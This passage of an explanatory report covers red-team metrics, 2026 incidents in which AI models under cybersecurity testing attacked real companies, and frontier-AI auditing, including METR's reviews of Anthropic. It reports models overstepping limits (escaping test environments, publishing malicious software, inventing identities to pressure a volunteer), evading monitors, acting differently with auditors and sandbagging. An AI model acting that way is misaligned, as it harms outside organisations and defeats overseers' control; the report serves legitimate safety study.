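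The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is often untrue. Suppose a team tries 100 different attacks, of which one always works and 99 never do. The success rate is 1%, but an attacker who tries all 100 is certain to succeed, while one who picks a single attack at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance. The team should therefore report whether a rate comes from many attacks that occasionally work or a few that work every time. The vendor can more easily fix the weaknesses behind a few reliable attacks.

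Success rates from different teams are rarely comparable, partly because teams count different things. In the 2025 contest, the 62,000 successes were about 3.4% of all attempts. The organisers reported 12.7% because they counted sessions, each of which could include several attempts. They also reported 100%, because attackers eventually achieved every target behaviour. All three figures are correct, so a vendor or a critic could cite whichever one suited them.

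The success rate of hidden instructions against agents fell from 27.1% in the first contest to about 3.2% in the second, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the first is a share of sessions and the second a share of attempts. The later attackers also had to conceal what they had done, and they faced different models and tasks. Agents may well have become better at resisting hidden instructions, but these figures can't show by how much.

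Other differences between tests are harder to see. Experts given a month and a cash prize will find more than employees given an afternoon. A model's safety filters may be on in one test and off in another. When a model is added to a contest late, attackers have already practised on the others, and the organisers of the 2025 contest warn that this may have raised the rate of successful attacks on OpenAI's o3.

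Judges make mistakes too. Suppose that 0.5% of attacks succeed, and that an automated judge catches all of these but also wrongly marks 2% of the harmless responses as successful attacks. The reported success rate will be about 2.5%, roughly five times the true rate, and most of the reported successes will be errors. This problem is worst for the most resistant models, so comparing them requires people to check the reported successes.

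Comparisons between products are most reliable when one team tests them all with the same attacks, judges, limits and number of attempts. Even then, a different set of attacks could change the ranking.

### Why finding nothing doesn't bound the risk

Red-team testers choose attacks that they know about and have time for, and real attackers are free to choose others. The testers' attempts are therefore not a random sample of what attackers will try, and no list of all future attacks exists to sample from. If a red team makes 3,000 attempts and none succeeds, the arithmetic that decision auditors use for random samples cannot justify the conclusion that fewer than one attack in a thousand would work.

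For example, three thousand unsuccessful text requests to the text-and-image model would not have ruled out that it often complied when someone used an image. Attackers also learn from their failures and share what works, so their success rate can rise after the test even if the product stays the same.

Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing a particular output, some sufficiently long prompt will bring it out. The model's refusals alone therefore can't guarantee that it will never produce that output, though an attacker may not be able to find the prompt with reasonable effort.

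A test that finds nothing still has some value. If capable testers spent six weeks on the recruiting assistant, tried every route open to an applicant and failed, an amateur with an hour will probably fail too. The testers can make that claim in their report if they describe their skill, time and access and list what they tried. They can also list what they didn't try, so that the next team can start there. A vendor can reduce the remaining risk by limiting the damage from a successful attack. If the assistant can open only one applicant's file at a time, nobody can use it to copy the whole database at once.

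### Tests that harmed outsiders in 2026

Developers also use AI models as the attackers. In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, testers ask a model to break into a simulated company and find a piece of secret information. The results indicate how much help the model could give a criminal. To measure its full abilities, testers often switch off the filters that normally block such requests. In 2026 several of these tests led to attacks on real organisations and people.

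| Models and test | How the models got online | First public report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models, in an isolated test environment | They broke out through a previously unknown flaw | 21 July |
| Anthropic's models, in tests built by the firm Irregular | A misconfiguration left the connection open | 30 July, with a fourth case in September |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, in a test by AISI | The testers had allowed internet access | 4 August |
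| Meta's model, in a test by Irregular | A misconfiguration left the connection open | 5 August |
| Google's model, in a test by Irregular | A misconfiguration left the connection open | 18 September |

Of these cases, only the first involved models breaking out of a closed environment. They entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into OpenAI's internal systems.

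That disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That is about one run in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 299 transcripts at random would have had about a 1% chance of seeing any of the six.

In four of the runs, the invented target company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In the fifth, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library for programmers. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model then used that company's stolen credentials to get further in. In the sixth, an internal research model broke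 into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic at first reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, added a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real targets in January. The first search had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access. Anthropic then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

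It also changed its explanation. In July it had described the cases as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, because Claude, in its written reasoning, treated the internet as part of a simulation. In September it judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their task recklessly. To test this, researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

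*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords to enter one company's system and used credentials it found in public to enter two others, then stopped when it recognised that the companies were real. *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) reports Google's position that the incidents caused no damage and were not misalignment, meaning that the model was not pursuing its task in ways its developer would reject. Google may be right, and stopping counts in the model's favour, but Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in July and withdrew it after closer study.

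Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the cases involving Irregular's tests are mainly about managing a supplier, because Irregular has attributed the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to the same problem. This usefully corrects the impression that four companies had independently lost control of their models. The shared problem explains how the models got online, but not why some of them kept attacking after signs appeared that the targets were real.

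The British case had a different cause. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its testers had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious, Mythos 5 invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

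Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Treating the nine runs as separate evidence would therefore overstate how precisely the test measured the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's case also shows that finding no problem in testing does not rule one out. Its pre-release checks had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that contained conflicting signs of whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted area. Anthropic has since added such tests and expects that other gaps remain.

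### Keeping a test contained

The tester has to make sure that a test cannot reach outsiders. In these cases, several people could have checked the connection, but nobody did it effectively. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. The fault affected tests from January onwards, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about it until July. A contract for this work should therefore name the person who checks, before each evaluation, that the environment is closed.

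Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to do the following:

- run the test in an isolated environment, normally without internet access;
- have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and preferably inside a second closed environment;
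- confirm that the task has a solution, since an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for one elsewhere;
- state which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet";
- monitor the run as it happens and stop it if the model leaves the permitted area.

Some evidence supports the advice on instructions. Anthropic's prompts included the false statement that the models had no internet access, which gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. None of the prompts specified which systems were allowed. Nobody had explicitly told the agents at AISI what they were prohibited from doing online either, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. When researchers reran parts of the Opus 4.7 case with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 kept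 attacking despite a good deal of contrary evidence, so testers can't depend on a model's cooperation.

Live monitoring would have had time to work, since each of Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The behaviour in AISI's runs began on 25 July, and AISI stopped them within an hour of an alert on 28 July. That alert came from general security monitoring because the test itself was not being monitored.

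What the monitor watches also matters. Anthropic found that some new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them, too, to treat everything as simulated. A record of network traffic doesn't have this weakness.

A model tested without internet access may appear less dangerous than it is, because real attackers have the internet, and the developer may then release it with too few safeguards. AISI has decided that testers must justify internet access in each case, and Anthropic permits it where the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted limits. Both arrangements seem reasonable, provided that the people who want a realistic result aren't the only ones who decide whether the test is safe.

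### Reporting harm promptly

When a test harms an organisation, that organisation needs to know first, because it may have to change passwords or warn its customers. Anthropic identified its first three cases on 24 July, notified Irregular and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. AISI took a week from detection to publication.

Other developers need to know too, since they may use the same tester. OpenAI's report on 21 July prompted Anthropic's search, which uncovered the fault in Irregular's tests. Irregular told the relevant developers in late July. Without OpenAI's report, the open connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

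The public learned about it more slowly. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed its case after the news site The Information revealed it. Two days later, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Irregular had declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients, because its investigation was continuing. Google's case became public on 18 September, about seven weeks after Irregular notified the developers, and again only after a newspaper reported it. Google says it made the three companies aware, so they may have known much earlier than the public.

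A testing firm has good reasons not to name its clients, and a report published before the repair could help attackers. Neither reason justifies an indefinite delay, and the second no longer applies after the repair. If the developer had a fixed deadline to publish, the tester would not have to choose between its client and the public. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for US federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure and described misconfigurations of this kind as "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

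Quick reports will contain mistakes. Anthropic's first report missed a case and made claims about what the models had believed that the company later considered too strong. But it allowed the affected organisations to start repairs in July. A longer investigation would have delayed those repairs by weeks, and the company could correct its explanation in September.

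## Safety audits of the companies that build the most capable models

According to Anthropic, its staff found the fourth of the company's cybersecurity incidents in August 2026, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates the abilities and risks of advanced AI models. METR had not yet read those transcripts, but preparing for its review led staff to notice a set of test runs that their first search had missed.

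Reviews like METR's are an early form of safety audit for *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The auditors check whether a company keeps its published safety promises and whether the evidence supports its claims about risk. Claims about risk are especially hard to check because the worst harms have not happened, so auditors can't count them the way a decision auditor counts wrongly rejected job applicants. They have to judge an argument about what a model could do, what it would do, and whether anything would stop it.

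Promises are easier to check, provided the auditor checks the right systems. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, until April 2026, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself. Before it did, someone who tested only the public product could have accurately reported that the filters worked.

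### What the auditors would examine

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI auditing, in which third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information rigorously check a developer's systems, practices, and safety and security claims. A system counts as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The proposal mainly concerns developers that keep their models' weights private, because open models raise different problems of access and control.

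These audits do not cover companies that only build products on someone else's model, so they would exclude the vendor of the scoring tool unless it had significantly extended the model's abilities. But Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a vendor is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk:

- **Intentional misuse:** a criminal uses a model to carry out a cyberattack.
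- **Unintended behaviour:** a model does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as permanently deleting important files.
- **Information security:** a thief copies the model's weights or customers' data.
- **Emergent social phenomena:** people become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, or a chatbot encourages self-harm.

Brundage and colleagues tested the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The four categories covered every incident that involved a frontier system and caused very serious harm. Leaving out the other incidents made the test easier to pass, and a record of past incidents can't establish that the list covers new kinds of harm. The list also deliberately excludes slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

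An auditor needs criteria for each risk, but existing rules provide them unevenly. The table shows how Brundage and colleagues compare company policies, two American state laws and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Risk | Company policies | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Partly covered | Partly covered | Fully covered |
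| Unintended behaviour | Partly covered | Partly covered | Fully covered |
| Information security | Fully covered | Fully covered | Fully covered |
| Emergent social phenomena | Partly covered | Not covered | Partly covered |

The two state laws alone provide no basis for an audit finding about emotional dependence on chatbots. An auditor would need to take criteria for such a finding from the company's own policy or from accepted good practice in the industry.

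### How an accurate audit of one model can mislead

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which auditors can make an "abstraction error" and misjudge a whole company by one of its parts.

Auditors may examine only the product that performs best on safety. A developer usually has many models and versions in use, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. In the case of Anthropic's contractor conversations, for example, the safeguard was missing from a part of the company's operations that the public never saw.

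A developer can also change the product without altering the model that the auditors tested, for example by switching on a new tool, relaxing a filter or sending some users' requests to a different model. The audit results then no longer match the product that people use.

A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe on its own. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window might still do harm when other software gives it tools and lets it work for hours. Strong controls can also keep the risk low when a model has worrying abilities.

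A company may protect its public product better than its research servers. A thief who copies the model's weights from a poorly guarded server can run the model without the public website's filters.

To catch such problems, the auditors would examine the company's models, software and computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. The hardware matters because training a large model takes a great deal of computing power. A developer's records of how it used its machines could therefore reveal a training run that nobody had mentioned to the auditors. If the company can't account for the machines' use, it may be hiding something or may not fully know what its own staff are doing.

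### Four levels of assurance

No auditor can check all this in a few weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much the auditors checked themselves rather than took on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What a reader could conclude | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; some internal documents | The auditors found no evidence that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to draw out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
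| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, records of incidents, interviews across the company | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
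| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it would cheat given the chance | Completely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Audits at the first two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are much less likely to catch fraud. At AAL-1 the auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such work would not count as an audit in some other fields. They include it because it is still better evidence than a company's self-assessment.

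An AAL-1 audit of the public product would probably not have revealed that the filters were missing. An AAL-2 audit could have, but only if the auditors had chosen to look at the contractors' systems. If a developer uses its models in 40 settings and auditors examine ten at random, there is a 75% chance that they will not examine the one setting where a safeguard is missing. At AAL-3, all 40 settings would be in scope.

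AAL-4 draws on arms control, where inspectors must assume the other side may cheat. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need it to verify a US-China agreement on AI safety. Inspectors would take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reported unaccounted-for computing power.

Deeper audits cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4. These estimates are all very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the front. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible in the first half of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

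Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, and stand to gain if audits become common. Even so, they place the best existing work at the bottom of their scale. The scale mostly measures time, access and independence, which is a weakness because auditors with months of access could still choose poor tests. Readers also need to know how auditors used their access.

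### Anthropic's argument that the risk was low

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a good example of what an outside reader can add. The report, published on 14 August, covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* (models pursuing aims their developer would reject) as low, up from very low in February.

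The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. The main ones are that:

- the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the abilities they would need to do harm without being noticed;
- the expected harm from the misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low;
- severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic has not discovered, is very unlikely;
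- the expected harm from undiscovered misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low;
- safeguards would probably prevent most of the catastrophic harm that could follow.

An argument in this form is useful to an auditor, who can test each claim separately. For example, if the models cannot act covertly, the risk may still be low even if the company is wrong about their aims. Anthropic also listed ways the argument might fail. The models might be better at acting covertly or recognise tests more often than it believed, or they might change suddenly as they grew. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. This may help to find errors but does not replace a review by an outsider.

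### What METR saw and what it concluded

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic had removed from the public one. Their position on Brundage and colleagues' scale is unusual because they read evidence about the company's safeguards that someone querying a model would never see, but did not have months of interviews and logs to check it against.

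Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed no conclusions during the company's check before publication. METR made small wording changes in response to Anthropic's comments and improved the method of an experiment.

METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its alignment training, the part of training meant to make models behave as intended. Limited capability may not keep the risk low for long, because developers keep making models more capable.

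Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has dangerous aims, a 1% chance that such a model would be able to carry out a catastrophic plan, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is:

0.20 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.1%

If a more capable successor raises the 1% to 50% and nothing else changes, the overall risk becomes 5%. The evidence that the first model was low-risk is therefore almost no help in judging the second. A company whose low rating depended on good aims or strong safeguards would have more reason to expect the rating to last.

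However, METR did not think the methods in Anthropic's report would reliably have detected a higher risk if there had been one. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) gives two of the reasons in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

Anthropic used a benchmark to measure models' covert capabilities, and treated a poor score as evidence that a model could not get past the company's internal monitoring. METR considered the benchmark a poor measure of that ability because it left out some tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. A model could therefore score poorly and still deceive the monitor. Models later used tactics of this kind in real incidents.

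The other reason concerns misalignment that appears only in some contexts. Anthropic had argued that undiscovered cases of this were unlikely to be severe. According to METR, some of the later incidents were of this type, which casts doubt on the argument that such cases are rare. The objection is strong because the argument relied partly on past experience, and the later incidents are evidence against it.

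METR could consistently agree with the conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it, because a company can be right that its models are low-risk and still lack a way to detect when they no longer are.

### What the unpublished material changed

The internal version included examples of worrying behaviour by models and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It also raised its estimate of the risk from two of the pathways Anthropic had considered, both involving models that sabotage safety research.

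Readers of the public report would therefore have formed too favourable a view, however closely they read it. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had removed.

It also made two main recommendations for reducing the risk. Anthropic should have a red team attack the monitoring from end to end, to test whether a model could get past the whole system and not just whether each part works. The company should also add to its list a pathway in which AI undermines the company's own decisions about safety. This could happen without any dramatic act, for example if staff relied on a model's misleading summary of a test when deciding whether to release the model's successor.

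### More access, less to publish

METR has also reviewed what Anthropic says about the risk of models automating research and development. Comparing these reviews with the one on misalignment shows how the terms of access affect what the public learns.

In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR found the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could substantially speed up AI research, and so add to the risk, well before automating it completely.

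On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

By November METR had much more information, including the private version of the August report and extensive other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This finding is more practical than another general judgement that risk was low, because such a threshold is useful only if someone notices when a model reaches it. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk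 report, so an auditor has to establish which version applied on which date.

| | May 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Automated research | Misalignment | Automated research |
| What METR used | The report and additional non-public material | The internal report only | The private report and extensive internal data |
| Anthropic's rating | Very low | Low | Low |
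| METR's view of the rating | Agreed, because of later evidence | Agreed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited | Agreed, but an early warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the November work, was a broader study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

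METR published everything it wanted to in October, but it had seen relatively little. It saw far more in November, though readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust. Neither arrangement is clearly better for the public. Anthropic had a serious reason for the cuts, because a safety audit should not publish a faster way to build dangerous models. But the cuts also prevent other researchers from checking whether METR read the evidence correctly, and METR reports that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

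The cuts did less harm because METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without the table, readers might not have known that anything was missing and might have judged the conclusions poorly supported.

Another reviewer besides METR is SecureBio, a research organisation that works on biological threats. It reviewed the chemical and biological weapons section of the February report. 春夏冬 reports that it received the unedited section's report, 110 pages of further material and, over two months, answers to more than 70 additional questions. SecureBio agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 added a very small but not negligible risk of catastrophe from known weapons, and a low but quite uncertain one from new weapons. Being able to ask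 questions matters as much as the number of pages, because it makes a reviewer less dependent on what the company thought to include.

Anthropic has since gone further and placed six METR staff inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk team.

### When a model recognises an auditor

Better access to a model does not help auditors much if the model behaves differently with them. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce reported a version of this problem, according to 机器之心's *面对对齐研究者，Claude会心虚* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet. Transluce said that Claude becomes less confident when it recognises that it is talking to an alignment researcher, a person who studies how to make AI systems behave as intended.

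Lower confidence can distort an audit, though it isn't the same as behaving well for an inspector and doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive anyone. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often Claude states wrong answers with too much certainty. If Claude hedges more with alignment researchers, and the auditor appears to be one, the audit will make Claude look more cautious than it is with ordinary users. Vohra and Ravikiran met a related problem when models recognised their fairness comparisons, though from the form of the question rather than from who was asking.

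The distortion can be large when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of ordinary sessions but in only 0.1% of those in which it recognises an auditor, and that it recognises the auditor in nine out of ten tests. The measured rate will be:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

That is about a seventh of the true rate. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. In 10,000 sessions, the auditor would expect to find 29 violations instead of 200.

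An auditor can look for the effect with a paired test like the name-swap test for hiring tools. The auditor asks the same 500 questions twice, once as an ordinary user and once after mentioning a job in alignment research, and someone who doesn't know which is which rates the confidence of each answer. If the ordinary user gets the more confident answer in 90 pairs, the researcher gets it in 40, and the rest are ties, McNemar's test gives (|90 − 40| − 1)² ÷ 130, or about 18.5, far above the usual threshold of 3.84. The auditor would then try other professions, since the model might hedge with any expert.

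Hiding the auditor's identity would help, but it is hard to combine with deep access, because switching off the filters or connecting through a special account may give the model a clue that it is being tested. Tests built from real past conversations reduce this problem. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors at AAL-2 examine a model's internals for signs of *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below its true ability.

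The company, as well as the model, can distort an audit's results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in secure environments where the developer can't watch them, to keep developers from training models to pass known tests.

### What developers have to do

Most of this work is still voluntary, but from January 2028 Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits of the developers it covers. It is separate from the state's law on AI in hiring.

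SB 315 lets developers redact the audit reports and gives the state no explicit right to see the full version. METR's experience suggests this could be a serious weakness. In October the removed material made Anthropic's monitoring look better than METR thought it was, and in November it included most of the best evidence. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, regulators as well as the board would get the unredacted report in some cases. At AAL-3, an oversight body would always get it and could also inspect the audit.

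If developers can redact material, the auditor should at least be free to say what kind of material is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it, as METR was. A regulator could then decide whether to press for more.

Yearly audits may also be too infrequent. METR's October review covered models as they stood in mid-July, and three months is a long time in this industry. Brundage and colleagues would add a review whenever a company releases an important model or has a serious incident. If a developer's low rating depends on its models' limited abilities, a more capable model should trigger a new review.

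At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act is still a bill and the Great American AI Act is a draft, so neither yet requires a developer to hire an auditor.

The White House has instead obtained a voluntary accord, dated 29 September 2026, in which six companies, including Anthropic, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. 春夏冬 gives its name as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Brundage and colleagues describe a problem with voluntary audits. Audits take money and time, so if only some developers commission them, the careful companies bear the expense while the public remains exposed to the least careful ones.

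Critics also object that the accord defines neither "auditor" nor "independence". One of these critics sells audits and would benefit from a definition that favoured established firms. The objection is still sound, because without these definitions signatories can choose very different audits. One company could commission months of work with access to logs, staff and model internals, while another could pay a consultancy to query its best-behaved model for three weeks, and both could say that they had hired an external auditor.

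The deadline does little to distinguish them because it applies to hiring the auditor, not finishing the audit. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so a company that signs a contract in late December will have no findings to show for some time. Until then, the most informative thing a signatory could publish is the contract's terms: what the auditor may see, what the company may remove from the report, and whether the auditor may tell readers about the removals.

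## How independent an auditor can be

A company that hires its own auditor also decides whether to hire that auditor again. The usual argument against this arrangement has three premises:

1. An auditor gains by pleasing the company that chooses and pays it.
2. The prospect of that gain changes what the auditor reports.
3. Reports would be more accurate if someone else chose or paid the auditor.

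If all three are true, someone other than the company should choose the auditor, pay it, or both. But any of them could be false. Auditors might value their reputation more than any one client, or they might be tempted but resist. An auditor with a guaranteed income might be careless instead of biased.

### What an auditor gains by pleasing a client

The most obvious gain from leniency is repeat business. Suppose the vendor of the scoring tool pays a testing firm $40,000 a year. If the firm fails the tool and the vendor goes elsewhere, the firm loses $200,000 over the next five years. If it wrongly passes the tool, it has a 5% chance of being exposed and losing $1 million of other work, an expected cost of $50,000. The firm therefore does better financially by being lenient, but if the chance of exposure were 30%, the expected cost would rise to $300,000 and it would do better to fail the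 tool.

The incentive therefore depends on who pays, how likely anyone is to check the auditor's work, and what clients want. A vendor has a reason to choose a strict auditor if its customers demand a trustworthy report, but not if it only needs a certificate for a regulator.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Disclosure is the easiest of these to introduce, but it only warns readers about auditors' financial incentives without removing them.

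### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these incentives change what auditors report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire a certified auditor to measure their emissions every year. The system had safeguards on paper. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports.

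Those safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system for two years and left the rest in the old one.

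| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the auditor | The regulator, very rarely | Engineering colleges, which measured 20% of the readings again without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors and as little as 35,000 for the rest |

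Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants in the old system, without telling the auditors. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a violation or a suspiciously clean result. Under the new system, such false reports were 80% less common, at about 6%.

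The plants in the new system also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked in both systems. When the researchers compared each firm's reports across the two, they found that the same firms reported higher pollution when the plant had not chosen or paid them. The reason for the difference is therefore unlikely to be just that the new system attracted more honest auditors. This is strong evidence for the second premise.

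The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the repeat measurements. They argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, a plant could bribe a centrally paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor who expects checks may still be lenient if leniency is how auditors get hired again. A law that copied only the central payment might therefore achieve much less.

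### How far the experiment carries over to AI

Random rechecking is best suited to audits that someone else can repeat. New York City could choose one in five hiring-tool audits at random, give the same records to another firm and compare the two firms' impact ratios. An auditor who falsified five reports would then have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one of them checked.

Safety audits of frontier developers are harder to check this way. Two competent teams can honestly disagree about the same risk report, which would not show that either had been lenient. Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and far fewer organisations can assess a frontier model.

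Truthful reports also need consequences if they are to change what companies do. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or disconnect its electricity, and it kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which probably explains why those plants cut their pollution most. An employer in New York is allowed to keep using a hiring tool whatever its audit finds, so more honest audits could make the published tables more accurate without leading to better tools.

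Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. Gujarat's old system left a lot of room for improvement, and AI auditors may already be more honest than Gujarat's were. Testing whether the results apply to bias audits would take little work, because repeating a bias audit requires only the records and some arithmetic.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

EU law includes the disputed arrangement in which a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

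Large accounting and consulting firms do much of the auditing. In the first round, for which platforms published reports in late 2024, EY audited Meta's platforms and FTI Consulting audited X. An auditor can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative opinion. If a platform fails a single duty, the overall opinion is negative. Negative opinions were common in the first round.

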